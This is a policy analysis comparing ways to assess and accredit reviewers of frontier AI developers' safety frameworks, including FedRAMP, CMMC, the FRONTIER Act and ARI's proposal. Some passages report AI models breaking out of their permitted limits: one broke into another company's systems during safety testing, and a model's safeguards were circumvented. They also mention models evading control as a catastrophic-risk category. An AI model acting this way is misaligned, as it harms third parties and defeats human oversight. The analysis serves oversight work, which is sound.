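The department must make the requirements binding by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (its contracting rules) or taking similar action. It must also weigh the security benefits against the harm from slowing AI development. The section requires a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026, 180 days after enactment, but sets no deadline for the framework or the new contract rules.

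In *The NDAA* (July 2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold still discussed the framework as forthcoming. They expected the department to favor speed, because Secretary Pete Hegseth had written in a January memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The progress report was due 27 days before the department suspended mandatory third-party certification under CMMC. The suspension doesn't block section 1513, which tells the department to build on existing programs only as far as feasible and doesn't mention third-party assessment. The 110 requirements also remain in force, so the department could still extend them to AI contractors. But if it copied CMMC's current assessment method, those contractors would mostly assess themselves. Self-assessment would be hard to justify for systems that need almost as much protection as a military command network.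 A government team like DIBCAC could probably assess those systems, since few companies build them.

### A government team for the models

Section 1533 of the same act covers the AI models themselves and gives the work to the department's own staff. A team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer must develop a standard way to assess the models the department uses and guidelines for judging models it might buy. Basumallik and colleagues describe no role for private assessors.

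The assessment framework has to cover performance, development documents, testing procedures, ethical principles, validation methods, and security under FedRAMP. Congress set no pass marks for these. The team will base the depth of each assessment on the risk of the model's intended use. That makes sense for a buyer, but a developer's safety framework covers what anyone might do with the model.

The timetable is slow. The department had until June 1, 2026 to set up the team, which has until June 1, 2027 to finish the framework. The department then has until January 1, 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 120 days to update its procurement processes so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, about eight months before the framework is due.

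The duty to assess covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes those used solely for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A targeting tool with 40 users could do more harm than a writing assistant with 40,000, so the number of users is a poor way to choose which systems to assess when a team can't assess them all.

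### What FedRAMP certifies in an AI service

FedRAMP treats an AI service like any other cloud service. For a chatbot, its assessors would check, for example, whether outsiders could read an agency's conversations, how the provider controls its administrators' access, and how quickly it fixes vulnerabilities. They would not test whether the chatbot could help someone make a weapon or check whether the developer follows its safety framework, so a correctly certified chatbot could still give dangerous advice.

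In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority in its 20x route to conversational AI services meant for everyday use by federal employees. Perplexity's search service and OpenAI's ChatGPT both had Class C certifications by early November 2026. The priority moves a service up the queue but doesn't add a review of the model, so an agency would be wrong to read "FedRAMP certified" as "safe AI".

Section 1533 uses FedRAMP more sensibly, as one item on a longer list. The department can rely on a FedRAMP certificate for hosting security and run its own tests on the model.

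### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The order sets up a voluntary process for examining the most advanced models before release. The National Security Agency runs a classified benchmark to identify which models the order covers, and the government manages the review period, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. Developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners who get early access.

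The reviews may build on tests by CAISI, which has voluntary agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says those tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The tests examine models rather than frameworks, so CAISI might find that a model is dangerously good at hacking without checking whether the developer had promised to withhold such a model.

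Secrecy is the main weakness of this arrangement. Earlier agreements between NIST and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major models before and after release. But they did not make the testing public or include every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A classified benchmark is even harder for outsiders to check. The argument for keeping some tests secret is that publishing a good test of hacking ability could help both hackers and developers who want to train their models to pass. The government can also use intelligence about real attackers, which a private assessor might never see, and it doesn't depend on the developer's fees.

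The process may be less voluntary than it looks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), alleges that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". It gives no examples, so the claim is hard to assess. If the claim is true, the process is worse for developers in one respect than FedRAMP or CMMC, because it can block a release without a published standard, whereas a contractor that fails a CMMC assessment knows which requirement it failed.

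### State laws and OpenAI's blueprint

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

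SB 53 therefore gives an outside assessor something to check but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Basumallik and colleagues describe both California's law and New York's RAISE Act as transparency requirements that set no substantive thresholds. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a federal draft, Illinois's legislature had recently passed its own bill, SB 315. ARI now counts three states with such laws and complains that none of the laws guarantees an adequate framework. Supporters can reply that publication had to come first, because assessors can't audit commitments that a company hasn't written down.

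On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for writing these state laws into federal law and then overriding them, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The blueprint would also strengthen CAISI. According to an annotated review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), CAISI would evaluate models but could not block their release, and private assessors would also have a role.

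Under OpenAI's plan, developers would follow one national set of rules instead of several similar laws. But the developer would still make the final decision after a bad result. That is much weaker than FedRAMP, where a provider can't certify itself if FedRAMP declines to.

Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints for federal legislation, according to ARI. Anthropic's own policy already favors letting third parties judge adequacy.

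### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first federal discussion draft with a licensing system for AI assessors, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). CAISI's director would license and oversee private "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one.

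It is less clear how far the IVOs would judge adequacy. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they would audit compliance with the draft's transparency requirements, which sounds like checking adherence. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defines, and the later bill uses that phrase as its test of adequacy.

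Critics mostly objected that the draft would have stopped states from regulating frontier AI development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little in return about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the preemption made it harmful overall. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft's defenders argue that one national baseline would support innovation and reduce fragmentation.

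On July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, its sponsors and four cosponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

The bill narrows the preemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports for frontier AI. They would keep their general laws and procurement rules. A state could therefore probably still ask for an outside review before buying AI, though it could no longer impose one by regulation.

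### The FRONTIER Act's two reviews

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, separates adherence from adequacy more clearly than any other instrument here.

The adherence review applies to "large" developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and must describe any material deviations. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the bill is looser than FedRAMP was in 2011 in that the auditor needs no license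 and the bill sets up no accreditation body for these audits.

The adequacy review would apply only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would also have to retain an IVO. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs and write minimum requirements for both frameworks and assessments. The Under Secretary would do some of what NIST and the accreditation bodies do for FedRAMP and CMMC.

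An IVO would report at least every six months. The steps after each report have short deadlines:

1. The IVO sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time, including any limits on what it could examine.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
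4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The first step might have helped in the GCC High case, where the assessors allegedly shared their doubts with FedRAMP only in private. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that couldn't get the diagrams it needed would have to record that where the government could see it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier result, which would allow the kind of rechecking that worked in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require a regular random sample.

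### A standard that weighs benefits against catastrophe

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve weapons, certain kinds of unsupervised harmful conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model evading control.

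This principle is reasonable but would work very badly as a checklist. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits and the worst incident it might cause would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of that incident at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 3% would calculate $30 billion and fail it. No existing test could establish which estimate is right. The calculation also leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the risk, which isn't a technical question.

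The sponsors partly deal with this by making each license applicant submit its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate before granting the license. But the Under Secretary approves methods one firm at a time. Unless the regulations prevent it, two IVOs could be licensed to use quite different tests, and a developer could hire the one whose test it expected to pass.

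A finding that a framework is inadequate would also have weaker consequences than a breach of the framework. A developer could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for each day the violation continues, if it doesn't comply with its own framework, refuses access to an IVO, or doesn't respond to a report. But section 5, which sets up the assessments, has no penalty for a framework judged inadequate. It requires the developer to describe its corrective actions but doesn't expressly require it to complete them, though the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

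If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Penalties would be up to $10 million per violation per day. The government, not the private assessor, would therefore have the power to stop a model. In the wide range of cases where a framework is inadequate but no catastrophe is imminent, the main pressure on the developer would be publicity.

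### Records, independence and immunity

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late because it lacks records made at the time of each decision and truly independent verification. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. But that preserves only the evidence an assessor happened to collect, which may not include a record, made the same day, of who approved a release and why. Germer therefore seems right about records, and an amendment could easily fix the problem.

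Independence is harder to ensure. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. But developers hire the IVOs that assess them, and there would be only a few very large developers. A firm that specialized in these assessments could get nearly all its income from the AI industry. A large auditing firm with other business would have less trouble staying independent, though it might know less about AI.

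Supporters of the bill can point out that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. FedRAMP has more discretion over whether to punish an assessor. The bill's rule would give an IVO a strong reason to record its doubts, but it might also lead the IVO to recommend so many corrections that it could never be blamed.

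The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The practical argument for protecting assessors from liability is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt any of them, and few firms might enter the market without protection. ARI accepts that limited protection could help start a market while government examiners do the same work alongside private firms. But it strongly objects to immunity for negligence once the public depends on private examinations. ARI has the better argument, since under the FRONTIER Act no government examiner would routinely repeat an IVO's work. The threat of losing a license is useful, but it doesn't compensate people harmed by an IVO's negligence.

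The bill got a warmer reception than the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and its auditing provisions. AVERI is an institute that promotes AI auditing, so its approval of the auditing provisions is no surprise. Purser also wanted further improvements.

### ARI's plan for government examiners

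ARI would start with government examiners because it believes no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Federal teams would test models and inspect safety practices at every company that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The inspectors would work somewhat like the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks.

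Private firms could take on some of the work in three phases:

- At first, the government does all the examinations.
- Once a designated official certifies that there are enough accredited verifiers for a type of risk, such as cyberattacks, the developer faces one examination by the government and one by a verifier that it chooses.
- In the last phase, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another. The government still does a share of examinations itself.

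Private verifiers would check only whether a developer follows its framework. The government would decide whether the framework is adequate by comparing it with federal minimum standards. ARI reasons that this is a public policy decision. The example with the 1% and 3% estimates supports that view, because an IVO that chose between them would in effect decide how much danger the public should accept.

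ARI also deals with fees more thoroughly than the FRONTIER Act. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. A cap would limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, and both verifiers and government teams would rotate. A marked difference between two examinations of the same developer would trigger a review. This closely resembles the Gujarat experiment, although developers would still choose one of their verifiers.

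The plan's weak point is that the government may not be able to carry it out. To review even a handful of companies, it would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well and keep them through changes of administration. ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring authority, perhaps like a national laboratory's. Without them, phase one could develop a backlog. Private firms would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, as ARI might point out, but they can usually raise salaries faster.

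The FRONTIER Act is more exposed to a shortage of assessors than ARI's plan. Its duty to hire an IVO takes effect within a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets a license, so a single licensed firm could trigger the deadline for every very large developer. Under ARI's plan, the requirement would take effect only after an official finding that there is enough capacity, which looks wiser after CMMC. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on the number of IVOs and their capacity, which would give Congress at least some warning of a shortage.

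### The arrangements compared

| Instrument | Reviewer | Who approves the reviewer | Who pays | What the review covers | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 (law) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Adherence to Pentagon security requirements | Depends on future contract rules |
| Section 1533 (law) | Defense Department team | No outside reviewer | Government | Whether a model suits its use | Department decides |
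| FedRAMP (law) | Private assessor, then FedRAMP | A2LA and FedRAMP | Cloud provider for the initial assessment | Adherence to cloud security rules | Service can't get or keep certification |
| Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency; may draw on CAISI's tests | No outside reviewer | Government | Capabilities of the model | Participation is voluntary |
| California SB 53 (law) | None required | None | No required review | Adherence, enforced by the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
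| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Third party chosen by the developer | Nobody | Developer | Adherence | Publication; possible daily fines for breaches |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Licensed private firm | Under Secretary of Commerce | Developer retains the firm | Adequacy, along with adherence | Publication and recommended corrections; possible suspension if the risk is imminent |
| ARI (proposal) | Government, later with private verifiers | Government | Developers, through a fund, for private verifiers | Both, with adequacy reserved for the government | Government penalties |

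Of these, only Section 1513 would necessarily work through federal contract clauses, and those clauses would cover security. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor ARI's plan would make a good review a condition of selling to the government. So if an IVO judged a developer's framework inadequate, the developer could keep its federal customers unless the agencies decided to leave. Section 1533's procurement guidelines could change this for the Defense Department, but they are not due until 2027.

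### Do audit rules favor the largest developers?

The FRONTIER Act requires no outside audit from a company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. A common objection to mandatory audits, that a big company can absorb the cost while a small rival can't, is therefore weak against the Act, though CMMC shows that the problem can be serious.

Audits cost little by comparison. Three yearly audits at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a limited audit, would cost $1.8 million, or 0.18% of the spending of the smallest company covered. A company just above the higher threshold, with $10 billion in spending, might pay $5 million a year for much deeper assessments, or $15 million (0.15%) over three years. These rough figures exclude the time of the developer's own staff, but they show no obvious advantage for the largest companies.

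A better version of the objection is that the largest developers would have too much influence over the standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding failed. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate widely accepted industry practices, which the largest developers have done the most to establish. A newcomer with a different and possibly safer approach might have to explain it to an assessor trained on OpenAI's or Google's methods. ARI replies that developers should contribute to the standards but never write them. That is the right principle, though any regulator would depend heavily on the developers' expertise at first.

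The thresholds could also favor companies that stay below them. ARI warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because more efficient methods may let developers match today's frontier models with less of it. It wants the regulator to adjust the threshold and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If a small company built a dangerous model cheaply, the regulator could not cover it without a new act of Congress.

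## Could one accredited review of an AI developer serve every agency?

Current law doesn't require a federal agency to accept another agency's review of an AI developer's safety framework. FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy covers only the security of cloud services. Congress could extend the presumption to safety frameworks, and one review could probably serve every agency on questions whose answers don't depend on which agency is buying. Keeping the review current and finding people who can do it well would be harder.

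### What agencies could share

A developer writes one safety framework for the whole company, protects its model weights the same way regardless of who buys the model, and tests for dangerous capabilities before the model has any customers. If twelve agencies each checked whether Anthropic had published its risk reports on time, they would all get the same answer. A review of a developer is therefore easier to reuse than a cloud assessment, which covers only the provider's part of a system that each agency sets up differently.

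But risk also depends on what an agency does with the model. One agency might have it draft letters for an employee to check, while another lets it approve payments by itself. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into procurement, with especially strong ones for areas such as health and defense. That would fit a shared review with extra checks for sensitive uses.

| Subject | One shared review | Each agency |
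|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Does the developer follow it, and does it meet a public minimum? | Does the planned use raise dangers the framework ignores? |
| Model weights | Would the controls stop the likely attackers? | Only relevant if the agency hosts the weights itself |
| Dangerous capabilities | What can the model do with its safeguards off? | Would the agency's data or tools make misuse easier? |
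| Safeguards | Do the standard ones work? | Do they still work with the agency's settings, or does it need looser ones? |
| Ordinary errors | General test results | How often does the model get the agency's own work wrong, and who checks? |

A mistaken approval would affect every agency at once, as it does under FedRAMP, and the damage could be harder to contain. An agency that loses faith in a cloud service can often switch to a competitor that a different firm assessed. With only two or three firms testing all the AI developers, probably by similar methods, one badly designed test could mislead agencies about every model on the market. The program could reduce this risk by having a second team repeat some of the tests using its own methods.

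### How long would a finding last?

A CMMC certificate lasts three years, and FedRAMP's older route relies on yearly assessments. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that pace it would release about 30 models a year, or 90 over the life of one CMMC certificate. Google may well slow down, and some releases are smaller versions of others, but even one major model a quarter would mean 12 in three years. Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in under five months.

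Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals, review new models and serious incidents as they come, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes constantly. Some of this already exists commercially. Desai (2026) reported in *Schellman CEO* that a recent joint offering from an accountants' association and the AI Underwriting Company includes quarterly retesting of AI agents.

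A full company audit takes too long to repeat before each release. The June executive order on voluntary testing gives the government 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months. So the company and its models need separate timetables, perhaps a yearly review of the company and a two- to four-week review of each important model.

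When a reviewer misses its deadline, OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation would let the developer release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that such a review would bind developers least when the reviewer is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Delays are easier to handle under a purchasing rule, because agencies can keep using the old model until the review is finished. The developer can still release the new model to everyone else, so it has less reason to fight the delay.

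### Events that would reopen a review

The table proposes events that would reopen part of a review before its next scheduled date.

| Event | What reviewers would reopen | What agencies would do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new or updated model scores clearly higher on tests of dangerous capabilities | Capabilities and safeguards | Keep the earlier model |
| The developer loosens a threshold or commitment | Adequacy of the framework | Continue, unless the change creates an immediate danger |
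| Someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards | Safeguards | Suspend uses open to the public |
| An intruder reaches the model weights | Weight security | Check whether the intruder could have altered the model |
| A model breaks out of its permitted limits, even in a test | Monitoring, and the tester's own precautions | Cut back what the model may do unsupervised |
| The assessor loses its accreditation | A sample of its findings, by another firm | Continue |

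Safeguards have already failed in this way. On June 12, 2026, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not been involved in the earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what Anthropic had changed. Under a rule agreed in advance, agencies would at least have known which finding was in doubt and what the developer had to do to restore it.

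Safety testing can itself cause security incidents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. The model accidentally got internet access after Irregular, an outside testing firm, made a configuration error. An AI accreditation program should inspect testers' setups as carefully as DIBCAC inspects the networks of C3PAOs.

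AI developers, like cloud providers under FedRAMP, would be tempted to call a large update a small one, so the program should run a fixed set of automated tests on every update and use the scores to classify it. The program would have to keep some of the test questions secret, or developers could train their models to score just under the threshold for a large update.

A loosened commitment is the event most open to dispute. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for regulation, and the developers would probably call some of these changes sensible corrections. If every loosened commitment led to a review, a developer might also promise only the minimum. A short check of whether the new version still meets the public minimum would usually be enough.

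### A shortage of experts

CMMC would have needed about 26,700 assessments a year. Khan counts roughly five frontier AI developers, and METR lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Two or three firms could review that many once a year, so the assessors' knowledge and the access developers give them matter much more than the number of assessors.

Khan and ARI say there is no real market of qualified auditors yet, but Desai, who runs the FedRAMP assessor Schellman, says the firm already provides accredited AI assurance. They probably have different kinds of auditor in mind. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. A review needs both, and neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular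 are technical evaluators, while firms like Schellman provide assurance. The government teams are CAISI and its British counterpart.

That makes half a dozen organizations named here, though there may be others. Few of those named have done anything like a full audit of a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access to models than ordinary users did. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their audit levels.

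Demand for external audits of AI developers is about to rise suddenly. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. They have not agreed on when the auditors must finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

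Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but Desai is right about the gap. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an agency would have trouble seeing the difference. But the audits will give auditing firms experience they could not have got before. FedRAMP's accreditor requires new assessors to spend a year on other inspections first, and the accord might provide similar experience for AI.

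AI developers employ many of the best experts. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems. A rival has the skill and a motive to find faults, but it may be lenient with a company that will review it next, and no developer will show a competitor its most valuable secrets. These exchanges are a good way to find technical problems, but they are a poor basis for a finding that agencies rely on.

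Accreditation doesn't guarantee an assessor access to a developer's systems or staff. Developers usually grant deeper access through confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Government buyers could change this more easily than an accreditation body. If a contract required the developer to give assessors the records, staff and model versions they need, the developer would risk losing the sale by refusing.

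### Is an accreditation body worth its cost?

Accrediting assessors would cost far more per review for AI developers than for CMMC, because there would be far fewer reviews. If an accreditation body cost $2 million a year to run, a figure used only for illustration, that would come to about $75 each over 26,700 CMMC assessments, but about $333,000 each over yearly reviews of six AI developers. The larger figure is a third of the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the starting price of a moderately deep audit. The $2 million would pay for supervising only two or three assessment firms, which CAISI could interview and test directly.

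The best argument for a separate body is that it would be harder to pressure. A White House that disliked an assessor's findings could press CAISI to drop the firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program with specialist endorsements. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. It could revoke accreditations, and the government would approve its standards. A separate body would make more sense if smaller developers also needed reviews, because the market would be larger.

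For now, the government could use an existing accreditor. A2LA already checks firms against ISO/IEC 17020 for many kinds of inspection, so adding a few AI assessors would cost it little. CAISI could write the technical exam. A new body created only for this program would depend on the program for survival, much as the Cyber AB largely depends on CMMC, but would have much less fee income than the Cyber AB.

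### What CAISI can afford

Congress allocated $10 million to CAISI for fiscal year 2026, according to a letter from House members that ARI (2026) published. A loan from a government technology fund brings the total to about $15 million, according to the think tank IFP. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns it, including work on Chinese models and international standards. Sexton would give it at least $100 million.

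Staff costs for reviewing every important model could take three-quarters of CAISI's $15 million. Suppose all six signatories of the accord released models at Google's autumn pace, and a team of four spent two weeks on each. That would mean about 180 reviews a year, which would require eight teams, or 32 people, if each team worked 45 weeks a year. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so the staff alone would cost $11.2 million. If only one model in four triggered a review, the cost would fall to $2.8 million.

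Khan questions whether the FedRAMP model is needed at all, given how few developers there are. Private assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, and five developers don't create that problem. The estimate above mostly supports Khan, as long as reviewers don't test every minor release. Khan concedes that the number of assessments could grow as model versions and internal uses multiply, which would make a mix of government and private assessors reasonable.

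Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than the budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that testing experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was still filling in when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) appeared in November. (By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

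### Few clients and many secrets

An assessor with few clients depends heavily on each of them. If three specialist firms shared six developers equally, each would have two clients and could lose half its income by upsetting one. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. ARI's proposed cap on revenue from any one developer wouldn't work for a specialist with two clients. A large firm that stayed under the cap might also sell the same developers their ordinary security audits. Assigning assessors and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would therefore matter even more in AI reviews than in cybersecurity.

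People will also move between developers and their reviewers. Khan considers this almost unavoidable, because the necessary expertise hardly exists outside the leading companies, and recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods. The periods can't be very long, because applying a rule as broad as CMMC's three-year bar to anyone who had recently worked for any developer might leave nobody to do the reviews. It would be more practical to bar reviewers from assessing a former employer for two years and make them sell any shares in AI developers.

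Trade secrets are easier to manage. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, with a shorter version for everyone else. But agencies that share a review can base their decisions only on what they can read. Khan warns that developers could cite "security" and "trade secrets" to justify redacting almost anything, and proposes filing an unredacted copy with a regulator. In a shared program, CAISI could hold that copy and tell agencies whether the redactions hide anything that affects their decisions.

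Classified tests are harder to share. In August, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for testing new models, which only a select group of companies would know, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. An official who signs an authorization based on a test should at least know what the test measured. CAISI could give agencies a short unclassified finding for each danger, with the model version, date and conclusion, while keeping the test questions secret.

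Even that would require CAISI to share its results. It has stopped publishing its research, and in June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to White House officials about reports that CAISI had received an order to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. A shared review could work without public reports, but other agencies would still need to see the findings.

### Agencies, CAISI or accredited firms?

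**Individual agencies** know how they will use a model, and they answer for the consequences. Separate reviews might also catch a flaw that a shared one would miss. But few agencies could judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, and some struggle to get access to a model at all. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids and other critical systems, still didn't have Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, according to IFP.

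**CAISI** takes no fees from developers and can use classified information more easily than a private firm. Because there are so few developers to review, it could also start sooner than a private market that doesn't exist yet. Its main weakness is political. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI also has little influence over the decisions that matter most. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as only peripherally involved when the administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

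Sexton contrasts the directive against Fable 5 with the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability that faced no such order. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon. Officials may have had unpublished evidence, so the contrast doesn't prove favoritism, but secrecy makes suspicion of it hard to dispel. Agencies would be less willing to rely on CAISI's findings if they thought the White House could change them.

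Accredited firms can pay market salaries and expand faster than a government office. They also keep a single political authority from controlling every finding, which Brundage and colleagues consider an important advantage. Events since they wrote in January 2026 have made it more important. But the firms are inexperienced, usually depend on the developers' money and have more trouble getting classified information than a government office would.

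CAISI should set the public minimum and test for dangerous capabilities, because those tests need government secrets and involve a public decision about acceptable risk. Accredited firms should check whether developers follow their safety frameworks and protect their model weights, which resembles the work these firms already do. Agencies should judge their own uses. If CAISI's funding stays at about $15 million and it has no permanent head, firms would have to run more of the capability tests while CAISI rechecks a sample. With $84 million or more and protection from interference, CAISI could probably review the few leading developers itself, and the case for accrediting private firms would be much weaker.

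### An illustration: one model, three agencies

The agencies in this example are real, but the developer, the projects, the rules and all the figures are invented.

In January, a developer offers its new model, Model A, to the Social Security Administration, the Department of Veterans Affairs and CISA. All three use a standard contract clause that requires a shared review. The program assigns an accredited firm and pays it from a fund that developers contribute to.

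The firm spends ten weeks checking whether the developer follows its framework and protects its weights. It reads records of past release decisions, interviews employees without their managers present and tests whether it can get unauthorized access to the weights. CAISI spends two of those weeks testing Model A with its safeguards on and off. It finds that the model is good at discovering software flaws but gives too little help with weapons to exceed the public limit.

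The resulting package lists the exact versions of the model, safeguards and framework that the firm examined. It also states that the firm could not verify whether contractors at an overseas data center can access the weights. The developer has 60 days to prove that they can't. A separate FedRAMP certification covers the security of the cloud service that hosts the model.

Each agency then decides for itself.

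| | Social Security Administration | Veterans Affairs | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Public chatbot about benefits | Summaries of medical records for doctors | Search for flaws in government software |
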